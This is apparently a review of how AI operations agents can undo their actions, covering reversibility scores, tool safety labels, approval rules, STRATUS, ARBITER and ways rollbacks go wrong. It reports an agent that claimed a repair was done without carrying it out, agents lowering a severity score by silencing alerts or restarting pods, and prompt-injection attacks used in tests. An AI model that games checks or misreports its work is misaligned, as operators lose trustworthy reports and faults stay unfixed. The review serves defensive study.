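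Zhai and colleagues also argue that better planning cannot remove the cost of an action already taken. This follows directly from their definitions, but it means that a company that wants its agents to be able to change course has to change the agents' tools, for example by adding a cancel function or moving irreversible steps to the end of the job. Zhai and colleagues measure a task's flexibility by the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible, *ρ*, and infer that a run of *n* actions will contain at least (1 − *ρ*)*n* costly ones on average. This holds only if the agent does not favour the idempotent or reversible tools.

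An agent can also use the classes to decide how far to go back. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the researchers changed the request partway through. One method returned to just before the earliest action that conflicted with the new request and had no exact undo. Its results scored 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for starting again, a difference that could be due to chance. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, while starting again discarded 11.41.

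POLAR works out the steps that would undo a proposed action and gives the whole set the score of its lowest-scoring step. Suppose undoing a plan on the hotel site means restoring an image, with a weight of 1, and refunding a guest, with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 for fees. The steps score 1 and 0.72 (0.9 × (1 − 0.2)), so the set scores 0.72. This is below the threshold of 0.80, so POLAR blocks the plan.

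A person chooses the weights for a score by hand, so it may be no more precise than a class. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. In one set of logged airline decisions, 37% counted as acceptably reversible at a threshold of 0.80 and 100% at 0.50.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and company. The small model Qwen3-8B improved from 0.35 to 0.46 on the airline tasks, but the much larger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the shop tasks. In the shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for.

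Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test on the airline tasks, the researchers removed nearly all of POLAR's information about how to undo actions, so it blocked almost every change. The gain was 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 for the full version. The scores also measure completed tasks, not whether POLAR prevented any harm. A company needs to work out separately whether someone can undo an action and whether the agent should take it.

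### Disagreement with the tools' own labels

Many tools already come with safety labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool's maker state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it reaches outside systems. Many other tools have no labels. The programs that run agents should then assume the riskier answer on all four points, but they differ in how strictly they do this. The MCP project (2026) warns that the labels are hints and enforce nothing, so a tool labelled read-only can still delete files.

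Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels with their own ratings of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They rated 62.1% of the tools R0, 5.8% R1, 3.4% R2, 7.3% R3 and 21.5% R4. They converted the labels into these classes by counting read-only tools as R0 and any other tools that reach outside systems as R4. Of the rest, they counted destructive tools as R3 and the others as R1.

They found usable labels for 481 tools, and the two ratings differed for 118 of these (24.5%). The class based on the labels was higher in 85 cases and lower in 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because the labels cannot express compensation and so could never produce R2.

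For 61 tools, the difference would change whether an agent has to ask for approval. An agent that followed the labels would run 20 of these tools without approval, although the researchers' ratings would require it. Ten of those 20 are labelled read-only, but the researchers rate them as irreversible. The agent would have to ask before running the other 41, which need no approval under the researchers' ratings.

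The researchers drafted their own ratings with the help of AI, so these figures do not show that the labels are wrong. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 of the drafts and reached a rating for 148. For 139 of these, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Only 75 of the 148 matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The AI made at least one plain mistake, proposing R0 for a browser search tool that has an option to write a file.

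Agreement was lowest for R1, the most important class for an agent that acts alone. Sufi reviewed all 31 tools with a draft rating of R1, kept one in that class and moved the other 30 to a higher one. A company should therefore test an R1 rating on its own systems before it lets an agent rely on it.

The share of tools in R4 is also weak evidence of how often agents take irreversible actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's customers. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic's Claude models made these judgements from single calls, with little information about the surrounding systems, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. Even at that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions daily.

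### Approval requests in recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi next estimated how often their scheme would interrupt people. They used records of 2,158 finished runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted the calls that would have triggered a request for approval. Of these runs, 1,209 were harmless, and the other 949 contained planted instructions meant to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The tasks came from two public collections that cover customer service, banking, travel and office work.

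The software asks for approval at R2 and above. Once an agent has read any data, a leak guard also treats every call that could send data outside as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. The planted attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

| Rule for asking | Requests per harmless run | Attack actions stopped for approval, out of 29 |
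|---|---|---|
| Ask only before severe actions | 0.90 | 9 |
| Ask before every write | 1.57 | 18 |
| Use the classes and the leak guard | 1.57 | 29 |
| Use the same rules, but treat opening a web page as an ordinary read | 1.56 | 18 |

Using the classes produced 1,904 requests in the harmless runs, nine more than the rule of asking before every write. At this rate, agents that handle 200 tasks a day would send people about 315 requests a day. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

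The scheme did better on attacks, but all 11 additional actions came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. A company could add that rule to the simple one without using the five classes. The result also comes from only 29 attacks on one model. Nobody was asked for approval, so the count doesn't reflect how a refusal might have changed the rest of the run.

Saving the old state first barely helped. The researchers simulated this for the 59 calls that added text to a file. The old state could be saved for 15 of them, but only one of those was in a harmless run, so saving it removed only one request from the harmless runs. Operations agents might benefit more, because a deployment's record is easy to save and restore. No one has counted the requests on a live cluster.

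### Tools with an undo step built in

One way to move more actions into R1 is to build the undo into the tool. In CoAgent, the system from the previous section, Lyu and colleagues write each tool in three parts:

- *Prepare* runs immediately before the change and saves whatever the undo will need.
- *Execute* makes the change.
- *Reverse* is a complete script that the software can run at any time to restore the saved state.

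For example, a tool that scales `reservation` first saves the current number of copies so that its reverse script can restore that number. A tool that applies a manifest saves the manifest it replaces. The agent therefore does not have to work out how to undo a change during an incident.

An action can be undone only while the data saved for undoing it still exists. CoAgent deletes this data when the agent's session ends successfully, because it is designed to settle conflicts between agents that are still working. If a fault appears the next morning, the reverse script has nothing to restore. An operator who wants to use such tools for rollback should keep the data at least as long as faults usually take to appear.

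Writing these tools by hand for a whole cluster would be a lot of work, so Lyu and colleagues had another agent, the ToolSmith, write them. The ToolSmith can inspect the cluster but not change it. The agent doing the repairs can use only the tools that the ToolSmith supplies, and requests new ones as needed.

The researchers tested this on 71 AIOpsLab tasks in random order and compared it with an agent that had an ordinary command line. Both used DeepSeek V4 Pro and had at most 40 rounds per task. The ToolSmith started with no tools and ended with 25, of which 13 read from the cluster and 12 made changes that a script could reverse. Half of them existed after the first 13 tasks.

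The agent with these tools passed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for the agent with the command line. It also took 20% less time and cost 14% less, including the ToolSmith.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap to how well each agent's tools guided its search, so undo is probably not the main reason. The agent with the command line could try almost anything and often kept searching until it ran out of rounds. The other agent had a short list of tools that suggested where to look. For instance, the tool name `list_service_ports` hints at comparing the ports, the numbered connections through which services reach each other.

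The design of the test supports this explanation. Of the four kinds of task, only mitigation required changing the cluster. The list of tools also grew out of earlier faults in the same collection, so it carried clues from one task to the next. The ToolSmith examined the cluster before each task began, which gave its partner a head start. To measure what undo adds, researchers would have to give two agents the same tools, remove the reverse scripts from one agent's set, and count how often those scripts helped the other agent turn a failed repair into a successful one.

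## Acting in small steps and undoing those that make things worse

A reverse script can undo a change, but someone still has to decide when to run it. This is hard during an incident, because the system was already failing before the agent touched it. STRATUS uses a rule that Chen and colleagues call Transactional No-Regression. The mitigation agent makes a limited number of changes, the software compares the system's health before and after, and the undo agent reverses the changes if health has worsened.

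### The severity score

The rule measures health with a severity score, a number that sums up how unhealthy the system is. For a system in state *s*, the score is

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*L*| is the number of unhealthy nodes (machines in the cluster), and |*V*| is the number of violated service-level agreements (promises to customers such as "99% of bookings finish within two seconds"). The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ can be any positive numbers. If the whole system is down, the score is infinite.

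Suppose the hotel company chooses weights of 1 for each alert, 3 for each broken agreement and 5 for each unhealthy machine. The faulty rollout has set off six alerts, broken two agreements and left one machine unhealthy, so the score is 1 × 6 + 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 17. The company has to decide how many alerts are as bad as one unhealthy machine, and the rule's results depend on that choice.

### How a transaction works

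A transaction is a group of commands that the software keeps or reverses as a whole. In STRATUS it has three steps:

1. **Checkpoint.** The mitigation agent records the state of the system.
2. **Execute.** The agent runs its commands one after another.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the system has not crashed and its score is no higher than at the checkpoint, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

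The rule rests on three assumptions:

- **One writer at a time.** Only one agent can change the system during a transaction. STRATUS enforces this among its own agents with a lock, but the lock does not stop an engineer or an unrelated script.
- **Faithful undo.** Undoing a transaction restores the recorded state exactly.
- **A bounded number of commands.** A transaction contains at most *K* commands, and Chen and colleagues set *K* to 20.

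To undo changes, STRATUS keeps a stack, a list from which the newest entry is always taken first. Before each change, it adds the current state of the affected resource. If an agent changes `geo` twice, the stack holds the original state of `geo` and, on top of it, the state after the first change. The undo agent restores the top entry and then the original state. In the opposite order, `geo` would end up with the first change still in place.

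STRATUS rejects any action that has no undo step, or replaces it with one that does. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also blocks commands that delete a namespace (a named section of a cluster), join several commands together or open an interactive session. Without these restrictions, about 10% of the commands the agents wrote with GPT-4o would have left them waiting for input that never came. Chen and colleagues admit that perfect undo remains difficult where an application keeps its own data or acts on outside systems. Exact undo often fails in shared systems too, because other people and programs keep changing them.

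They chose *K* by running agents on all of AIOpsLab's problems with limits of 3 to 30 steps. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved none of the problems with a limit of 3 steps and 53.5% with a limit of 10, and its success rate levelled off after about 15. These results support allowing enough commands to finish a repair, but they do not show that 20 commands are safe, because the test measured successes and not damage.

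### The guarantee and its proof

Let *b* be the score, *μ*, of the state in which the detection agent finds the failure. The lemma is that *μ*(*s*) ≤ *b* for every externally visible state *s*, meaning any state outside a transaction. It therefore does not cover the states between a transaction's first and last commands.

The proof is by induction. It shows that the claim is true at the start and that each step keeps it true. At the start, *μ*(*s*₀) = *b*. Now suppose that some visible state *s*ᵢ has a score of at most *b*. There are three possibilities for the next visible state, *s*ᵢ₊₁:

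- An agent reads something. Reading changes nothing, so *s*ᵢ₊₁ = *s*ᵢ and the score is still at most *b*.
- A transaction commits. The rule allows this only if *μ*(*s*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ *μ*(*s*ᵢ), and *μ*(*s*ᵢ) is at most *b*.
- A transaction aborts. By the faithful undo assumption, *s*ᵢ₊₁ = *s*ᵢ.

The claim therefore holds for every visible state. The one-writer assumption matters because, without it, another agent could change the system between the checkpoint and the comparison. The proof does not depend on the limit of 20 commands, which only keeps each transaction short.

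The lemma does not guarantee a repair, since an agent that does nothing also satisfies it. Because the rule rejects only changes that raise the score, useless changes that leave it the same can build up.

### Test results

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab and the 18 in ITBench, another collection of practice incidents. The table shows the results with GPT-4o.

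| Collection | Agent | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | STRATUS | 69.2% (9 of 13) | 812 seconds |
| AIOpsLab | AIOpsLab's own agent | 46.2% | 223 seconds |
| AIOpsLab | Flash | 38.5% | 154 seconds |
| AIOpsLab | ReAct | 23.1% | 46 seconds |
| ITBench | STRATUS | 50.0% (9 of 18) | 1,721 seconds |
| ITBench | ITBench's own agent | 9.2% | 252 seconds |

STRATUS was slower largely because it could retry up to nine times. It retried at least once on more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems. With the weaker GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, it solved 23.1% of all the problems. All three models date from 2024.

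To find out what undo contributed, the researchers removed it and then removed retries as well.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| No retry | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt. In these tests, STRATUS restored the original state after every failed repair, even one that had not made things worse. The comparison therefore supports undoing failed repairs but does not test the severity score.

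Undo made no difference on ITBench. In eight of its problems, restarting the failing pods (Kubernetes' name for running copies of a service) cleared the alerts, because the program that injected the fault did not recognise the new pods. In a real system, a wrong setting or a broken disk would survive a restart. The agent also noticed many of its bad commands and corrected them on the next attempt, such as one that set an image name the model had made up.

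The AIOpsLab figure also comes from the best of five settings that Chen and colleagues tried for the randomness of the model's output. At the other four, STRATUS solved between 33.3% and 56.4% of the problems.

Clark and colleagues, who include four of STRATUS's designers, later ran STRATUS with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their 90 SREGym problems. It repaired 78.5% of the faults, the highest rate of any agent they tested, which they attribute to undo and retry. But Claude Code, a general programming agent, repaired 75.6% with the same model. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS's rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's was little changed at 76.3%. These results suggest that the large gain on AIOpsLab may not carry over to newer models and noisier systems, though they don't isolate the effect of undo because the two agents differ in many other ways.

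Retrying did seem to help when STRATUS had misdiagnosed the fault. Without the disturbances, it still repaired 61.5% of these faults, making an average of 3.8 attempts, compared with 1.9 after a correct diagnosis.

### Harm in the middle of a transaction

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with invented scores for several repairs, including these three:

| Repair | Score before, during and after the commands | Decision | Visible scores |
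|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commit | 12 → 9 |
| Upgrade a service | 15 → 22 → 11 | Commit | 15 → 11 |
| Install a bad image by mistake | 15 → 24 → 30 | Abort | 15 → 15 |

The middle scores described as hidden are hidden only from the other agents. Customers still use the system while its score is 30. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), which proposes transactions for agents, describes the effects of incident response as immediately visible and often irreversible.

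Suppose each failed attempt on the hotel site takes bookings offline for two minutes. Ten attempts would leave guests unable to book for a total of 20 minutes, and the visible score would never rise. The limit of 20 commands does not prevent this, because a single command can shut down a service.

A measure that adds up harm over time would count those 20 minutes. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, a test in which new faults keep arriving while the agent works, use

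*D* = ∫ min{1, *e*(*t*) + *ℓ*(*t*)} *q*(*t*) d*t*

where *e* is the share of requests that fail, *ℓ* is the share slower than 2.5 seconds and *q* is the number of requests per second. If the hotel site receives 50 requests a second, each two-minute outage adds 6,000 to *D*, whatever the score is afterwards.

They then divided each agent's *D* by the *D* of a run in which nobody intervened. One method, which looks up live measurements and makes a single plan each time it runs, did 50% more harm than doing nothing when it used Kimi K2.5, but 6.5% less when it used GPT-5.6 Luna. Differences between runs may explain part of this, and STRATUS was not among the methods tested. Still, an operator should compare an agent's results with what happens when nobody intervenes, as well as with the state in which the agent found the system.

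The company can also check the score after every command and undo the transaction as soon as the score exceeds a ceiling. In the table, a ceiling of 23 would stop the bad image at 24 and allow the other two repairs. A ceiling of 17 would block all three, because good repairs also make things worse for a while.

### Faults that spread while agents read

A live system can get worse during the minutes an agent spends reading logs, but the proof treats reading as harmless because it changes nothing. Suppose the hotel cluster's score is 17 at detection and rises to 25 before the repair starts. The repair brings it down to 22, so the transaction commits. The agents have followed the rule, but the visible score is now above 17, so the lemma is false.

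It is still true that no committed transaction ends with a higher score than it started with, but this weaker claim doesn't show that the agent's commands caused the change. If a useful repair lowered the score by 4 while the spreading fault raised it by 6, STRATUS would undo the repair. STRATUS might also keep a harmful change because traffic fell at night. Where possible, the company can use a canary release and compare the changed copies with the others, since a general rise or fall in traffic should affect both groups.

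Undoing a change may not restore the old score either. Clark and colleagues describe a metastable failure, in which a problem outlasts the brief disturbance that started it. They staged one on the Hotel Reservation application by setting very short time limits on requests and allowing up to 30 retries. They then sent 3,000 requests a second and briefly overloaded the processors. Requests timed out, the services sent them again, and the extra requests kept the system overloaded. If an agent's change sets off such a failure, restoring every Kubernetes record will not necessarily stop the retries. The repair in this test also required removing a resource limit and restarting the application.

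### Changes that lower the score without repairing the fault

Suppose the agent on the hotel cluster, where the score is 17, silences five of the six alerts:

| State | Alerts × 1 | Broken agreements × 3 | Unhealthy machines × 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Five alerts silenced | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Five alerts silenced and another agreement broken | 1 | 9 | 5 | 15 |

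The fault remains in both later states, but either would pass STRATUS's rule. In the last row, the agent has made service worse for guests and still lowered the score. The company can prevent this way of lowering the score by not letting the agent change the alerting rules.

The restarts on ITBench had a similar effect without any tampering, because they cleared the alerts but left the underlying defect. *Incident-Arena* (2026), another test of operations agents, counts it as an exploit if an agent deliberately uses a temporary recovery to pass the test's checks. In production, a restart can be a sensible first step if someone still looks for the cause.

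Even alerts that no one has tampered with are a rough measure. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a company whose engineers receive alerts from more than 200 systems. Many of its alert rules overlap, and rigid thresholds set off false alarms during normal fluctuations. One fault can therefore add several points to the score, and a harmless fluctuation can make a good repair look bad. If the score counts broken agreements instead, an agreement that fails for 5% of guests adds as much as one that fails for all of them, and wrong dates in the booking database may add nothing.

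### Deciding when an agent should stop

In STRATUS, Chen and colleagues count a repair as finished only when the alert has cleared, test requests succeed, and pods and storage volumes are healthy. They do not rely on the severity score for this decision.

Each check can catch faults that the others miss. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program file. Every pod looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. The agent kept looking, found the wrong file and corrected it. All 120 requests in the next test then succeeded.

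In another problem, on the hotel-booking application, the agent wrote a four-step repair plan, carried out none of it, and reported that the repair was done. All 117 test requests failed, so STRATUS made the agent try again, and it eventually solved the problem.

But combined checks cover only what their designers thought to test. If the test requests include hotel searches but no bookings, all three checks can pass while `reservation` is broken.

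An agent that waits after each repair can detect repairs that work only briefly. Clark and colleagues keep watching the system after repairing a metastable failure, because the system may relapse. Tian and colleagues likewise count a repair as successful only if the symptom goes away and does not return. Waiting makes incidents longer, and a ten-minute wait after each of ten attempts adds 100 minutes. If the agent keeps its lock while it waits, no other agent can make a repair. A bad change also keeps affecting guests until the wait ends, unless the software can undo it early. No practical wait is long enough to reveal a fault that takes days to appear, such as a slow memory leak.

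### ARBITER's four permitted actions

A company can also limit the damage by allowing fewer kinds of change. ARBITER, the Kubernetes repair system that Habibi and Leon-Garcia published in July 2026, permits only four:

| Action | Limit | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add a copy of a service | One copy | Yes |
| Change a service's processor allocation | A tenth of a processor | Yes |
| Move a pod by evicting it from its machine | One pod | No |
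| Return a deployment to its earlier image | No increase in capacity | No |

An ordinary program checks each proposal against these limits, a list of forbidden targets, and the current state of the cluster. For the two monitored actions, it saves the old settings and restores them if pods stop being ready. Checking readiness is a narrower test than STRATUS's score, because a pod can be ready and still give wrong answers. The program records the other two actions as successful without monitoring them for harm.

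Habibi and Leon-Garcia staged ten faulty rollouts, and ARBITER chose to restore the old image every time. Repairs took about 80 seconds on average. The planner in these runs followed fixed rules and used no language model. It took the name of the old image from a log of recent changes instead of requesting the previous version from Kubernetes. This avoids the mistake in the bad handoff, where undoing the latest rollout restored the fault on `geo`.

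They compared this with Kubernetes' ordinary autoscaler, which adds copies when processors are busy. In the five runs where the faulty image used a lot of processor time, the autoscaler started more copies of it. In the other five, the image was slow without keeping the processor busy, so the autoscaler did nothing, and the application handled 183 of the 400 requests sent each second, compared with 398 under ARBITER.

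In another test, a service further down the application caused the delays that users saw at the front. ARBITER chose the right service in all five runs with its fixed rules and in all five with Claude Sonnet. The runs with Sonnet are little evidence of the model's judgement, because a program would have rejected any proposal to add copies or processor time elsewhere. The slowest 1% of requests took at least 4.4 seconds in the typical run with Sonnet, compared with 3.1 seconds for the autoscaler and 2.4 seconds for the fixed rules. Some of the delay with Sonnet probably came from the time the model took to answer.

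The researchers also had ARBITER move a pod off a machine that another program was overloading. It completed the move in all five runs, but the application handled an average of 561 requests a second, compared with 620 with the autoscaler alone. These averages include the period before the repair, so the move may not have caused the lower rate, but completing the intended action is not evidence that users are better off.

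The program enforced its limits, rejecting all 11 malformed or dangerous proposals that the researchers wrote to test it, including one to delete a namespace. It also rejected a model's proposal to add three copies when the limit was one. But every action in the experiments required approval, which the test software gave automatically. The researchers also report no case in which the monitoring had to reverse a bad change, so the tests are better evidence that ARBITER chooses the right repairs than that it can recover from a wrong one.

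### A network system with a waiting period

The network-repair system that Malik describes limits what its agents may attempt, in addition to using a waiting period and automatic rollback. Before a change, the system estimates which customers a failure would affect and checks that other equipment could take over. If the possible damage is too great, it blocks the change and calls an engineer.

The system Malik describes also has "circuit breakers": if the agents' repairs for one kind of incident fail too often within a set time, the agents lose some of their authority over that kind of incident. This addresses a weakness in STRATUS's rule, which applies to each transaction separately and so would allow the same harmful attempt again the next day.

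Malik reports that the system takes unnecessary action in less than 5% of cases and that none of these affected customers. Automatic rollbacks occurred in "a small percentage" of attempts, and all finished in time. He again gives no counts, so it is unclear how many bad changes the rollbacks have dealt with. The only similar production figure in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* comes from the operator of a system called DualLane, who reported 7.1% agent-induced errors after more than a year. That figure may not measure the same thing as Malik's "less than 5%".

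| System | What it saves before a change | What triggers an undo |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | The state of each resource it changes | A higher severity score, a crash or, in the tests, a repair that failed |
| ARBITER | The number of copies and the processor allocation | Pods that stop being ready, for two of the four actions |
| Malik's system | The device's configuration | Failed health checks, or measurements that get worse during the waiting period |

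A company could combine ARBITER's short list of actions, STRATUS's checks and Malik's waiting period. All three systems still need the undo to work, and none of the published results show how often an automatic undo restored the old state exactly.

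## How automated rollbacks go wrong

A rollback can do harm even when it restores the old state exactly, because other things have usually changed since that state was recorded. Colleagues may have added work, someone may have deployed a security patch, or a bank may have moved money. No study has measured how often such errors occur in live systems, and the evidence comes from small experiments, users' bug reports and a few incidents.

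### Erasing later work

The simplest way to undo an agent's change to a file is to save a copy beforehand and restore it afterwards. If a colleague has edited the file in the meantime, restoring the copy erases that edit too.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. A snapshot restore puts the whole saved file back. A conditional restore does so only if the file is still exactly as the agent left it. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's edit.

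| After the agent's edit | Snapshot restore | Conditional restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and changes nothing | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and changes nothing | Stops and changes nothing |

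Each case gave the same result on all four test files. The colleague always finished editing before the restore began, so the experiment doesn't cover edits made between the check and the restore.

The database test is more worrying for anyone who automates rollback checks. An agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table. The database then matched its original state, so a program comparing the two states would have reported a perfect rollback even though the row was gone. In Git, the usual command for stepping back one commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's commit in place.

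Agents can lose each other's work in the same way. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what happens when agents return to a saved state, cites users' complaints that undoing one agent's changes in the programming tool Cursor also undid those of unrelated agents.

A rollback may overwrite someone else's edit if the record no longer matches what the agent left. To detect this, the software has to save the state after the agent's change as well as the state before it. It should also compare and restore in a single step, so that no edit can arrive in between. Waghmare and Sufi did this with a database command that restored a row only if it still held the agent's value. The command restored the row when a colleague had changed a different one, and did nothing when the colleague had changed the same row.

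Checking the whole record can be too strict. If an autoscaler adjusts the number of copies of `reservation` every few minutes, the record will almost never match, and the software will block nearly every rollback. Comparing only the fields that the agent changed avoids this.

### Removing fixes along with the fault

Returning to the last good version of a program removes a faulty change, but it also removes any useful changes released after it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". A pull request is a proposed code change that a team reviews before adding it to the program.

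Suppose a team deploys a program six times an hour and takes 90 minutes to notice a fault. By then, it has deployed nine more changes on top of the faulty one (6 × 1.5). Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe organisations that aim for up to four times as much output with AI. At four times the rate, or 24 deployments an hour, the team would deploy 36 more changes in the same 90 minutes. To keep the number at nine, it would have to notice the fault in 22.5 minutes.

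If we assume that one change in 50 repairs something the company cannot do without, the chance that a rollback removes at least one such repair rises from about 17% with 9 changes (1 − 0.98⁹) to about 52% with 36 (1 − 0.98³⁶). These counts include only changes to the same program, so the problem is smaller for a company that deploys `geo` and `reservation` separately than for one that ships its whole site as a single image.

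A rollback is most dangerous when it removes a security patch. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that let attackers run code on a web server without logging in. According to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the fixed versions were 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35.

Suppose the hotel company's web pages run on PHP. The image `web:60` dates from 20 October, and `web:61`, from 22 October, contains the patched PHP and a new booking form that turns out to be broken. Rolling back to `web:60` fixes the form but reopens both security holes. Every health check passes, because the holes do not affect ordinary visitors. Attackers were already looking for such servers. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* dates the first attempt on Amazon's decoy servers to 17 October.

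A version that was safe in October may not be safe now. In November, the PHP developers released 8.5.13 and matching updates for older branches, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. One of the new flaws gets around the October fix, according to Root.cz's Czech report *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu*. Version numbers are also unreliable because Linux distributors often add a fix without changing them. Root.cz advises administrators to look up each flaw's identifier in the distributor's security notices.

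The company should therefore scan the old image for known flaws just before a rollback, even if it was clean when the team built it. If the scan finds a critical flaw, the team can build a new image that combines the old booking form with the patched PHP. This takes longer than restarting an old image, so it helps to practise it before an incident. If there is no safe version, the company may have to take the pages offline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider this for any system they could not patch at once.

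### Old code with new data or settings

New versions of a program often need a different database structure, which engineers create with a script called a migration. Suppose release 41 of `reservation` includes a migration that replaces the column `guest_name` with `first_name` and `last_name`. If an agent then restores release 40, every booking fails because the old program uses `guest_name`, which no longer exists.

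Errors like this are easy to see. It is worse if the older release can still read the data but misinterprets it. For example, release 41 might mark some bookings as "on hold", and release 40 might treat any status it does not recognise as cancelled. After a rollback to release 40, the hotel would sell the same rooms twice with no errors in the logs.

Teams usually avoid the structural problem by spreading a migration over several releases. Release 41 adds the new columns but keeps filling in the old one. A later release stops using the old column, and the team deletes it only when nobody will need to return to a version that reads it. This duplicates data and adds a clean-up step that people forget. Software can also compare the migrations that have run on the database with those the old version was built for. If it finds an extra one, someone should start the old version against a copy of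 the current data before the rollback.

Settings can cause the same trouble, as happened at the stockbroker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. This case predates AI agents and involved ordinary trading software and human technicians. The account below follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

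Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop sending orders when the customer's order was complete.

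In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. Staff tried to stop this by removing the new code from the seven working servers. Orders still arrived with the flag set, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, the servers made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC order does not give the share of the loss that came after the rollback.

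The servers with the newest code were the ones that worked. Comparing the eight servers would have shown that removing this code, though a natural first step when trouble starts on launch day, was a mistake. Trying the removal on one server first would probably have shown this too, because a second server would have started to misbehave. A rollback is a change to production, so it should be released gradually like any other change.

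From about 8 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and no one acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the deployment could have prevented the failure, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An agent also needs to be able to disconnect the system. If it can only choose between versions, it may keep switching between two bad ones while the system keeps sending orders.

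### Repeating payments after a restore

Many software frameworks for building agents can save a checkpoint of an agent's conversation and progress, then restore it after a crash. The restored agent has no memory of what it did after the checkpoint, but the effects of those actions remain.

Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to send $500 to a man called Bob:

1. The framework saves a checkpoint.
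2. The agent makes up a reference number and sends the $500.
3. The agent asks Bob's own service to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed answer, and the agent crashes.
4. The framework restores the checkpoint, from before the payment.
5. The agent makes up a different reference number and sends $500 again.

Banks and payment companies normally catch repeated requests by their reference number or key. This works for an ordinary program, which resends the same request with the same key after a crash. A language model writes a new request with a new key, so the bank makes a second payment. A payee could also cause the crash on purpose and get paid each time.

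The researchers tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running on the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. The researchers had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the result shows that a restore can cause a double payment but gives little indication of how often this happens in practice.

Rolling back an agent can also restore an approval it has already used. In a second test, a manager approved deleting one customer's data, and the agent deleted it. An employee then rolled the agent back to just after the approval and told it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

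The same researchers surveyed 12 frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once. Users had complained of emails sent twice and customers charged repeatedly. These complaints show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not how often. There is little research on it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a review of 435 works, found much more on storing and retrieving what agents know than on recovering from errors in that knowledge.

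Zheng and colleagues propose a program, ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the program returns the earlier result instead of repeating the call. If a payment's recipient or amount has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. They have not built ACRFence, and the comparing model could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends the idea with a working fix in the software that saves the checkpoints, and tests how five frameworks behave when they resume.

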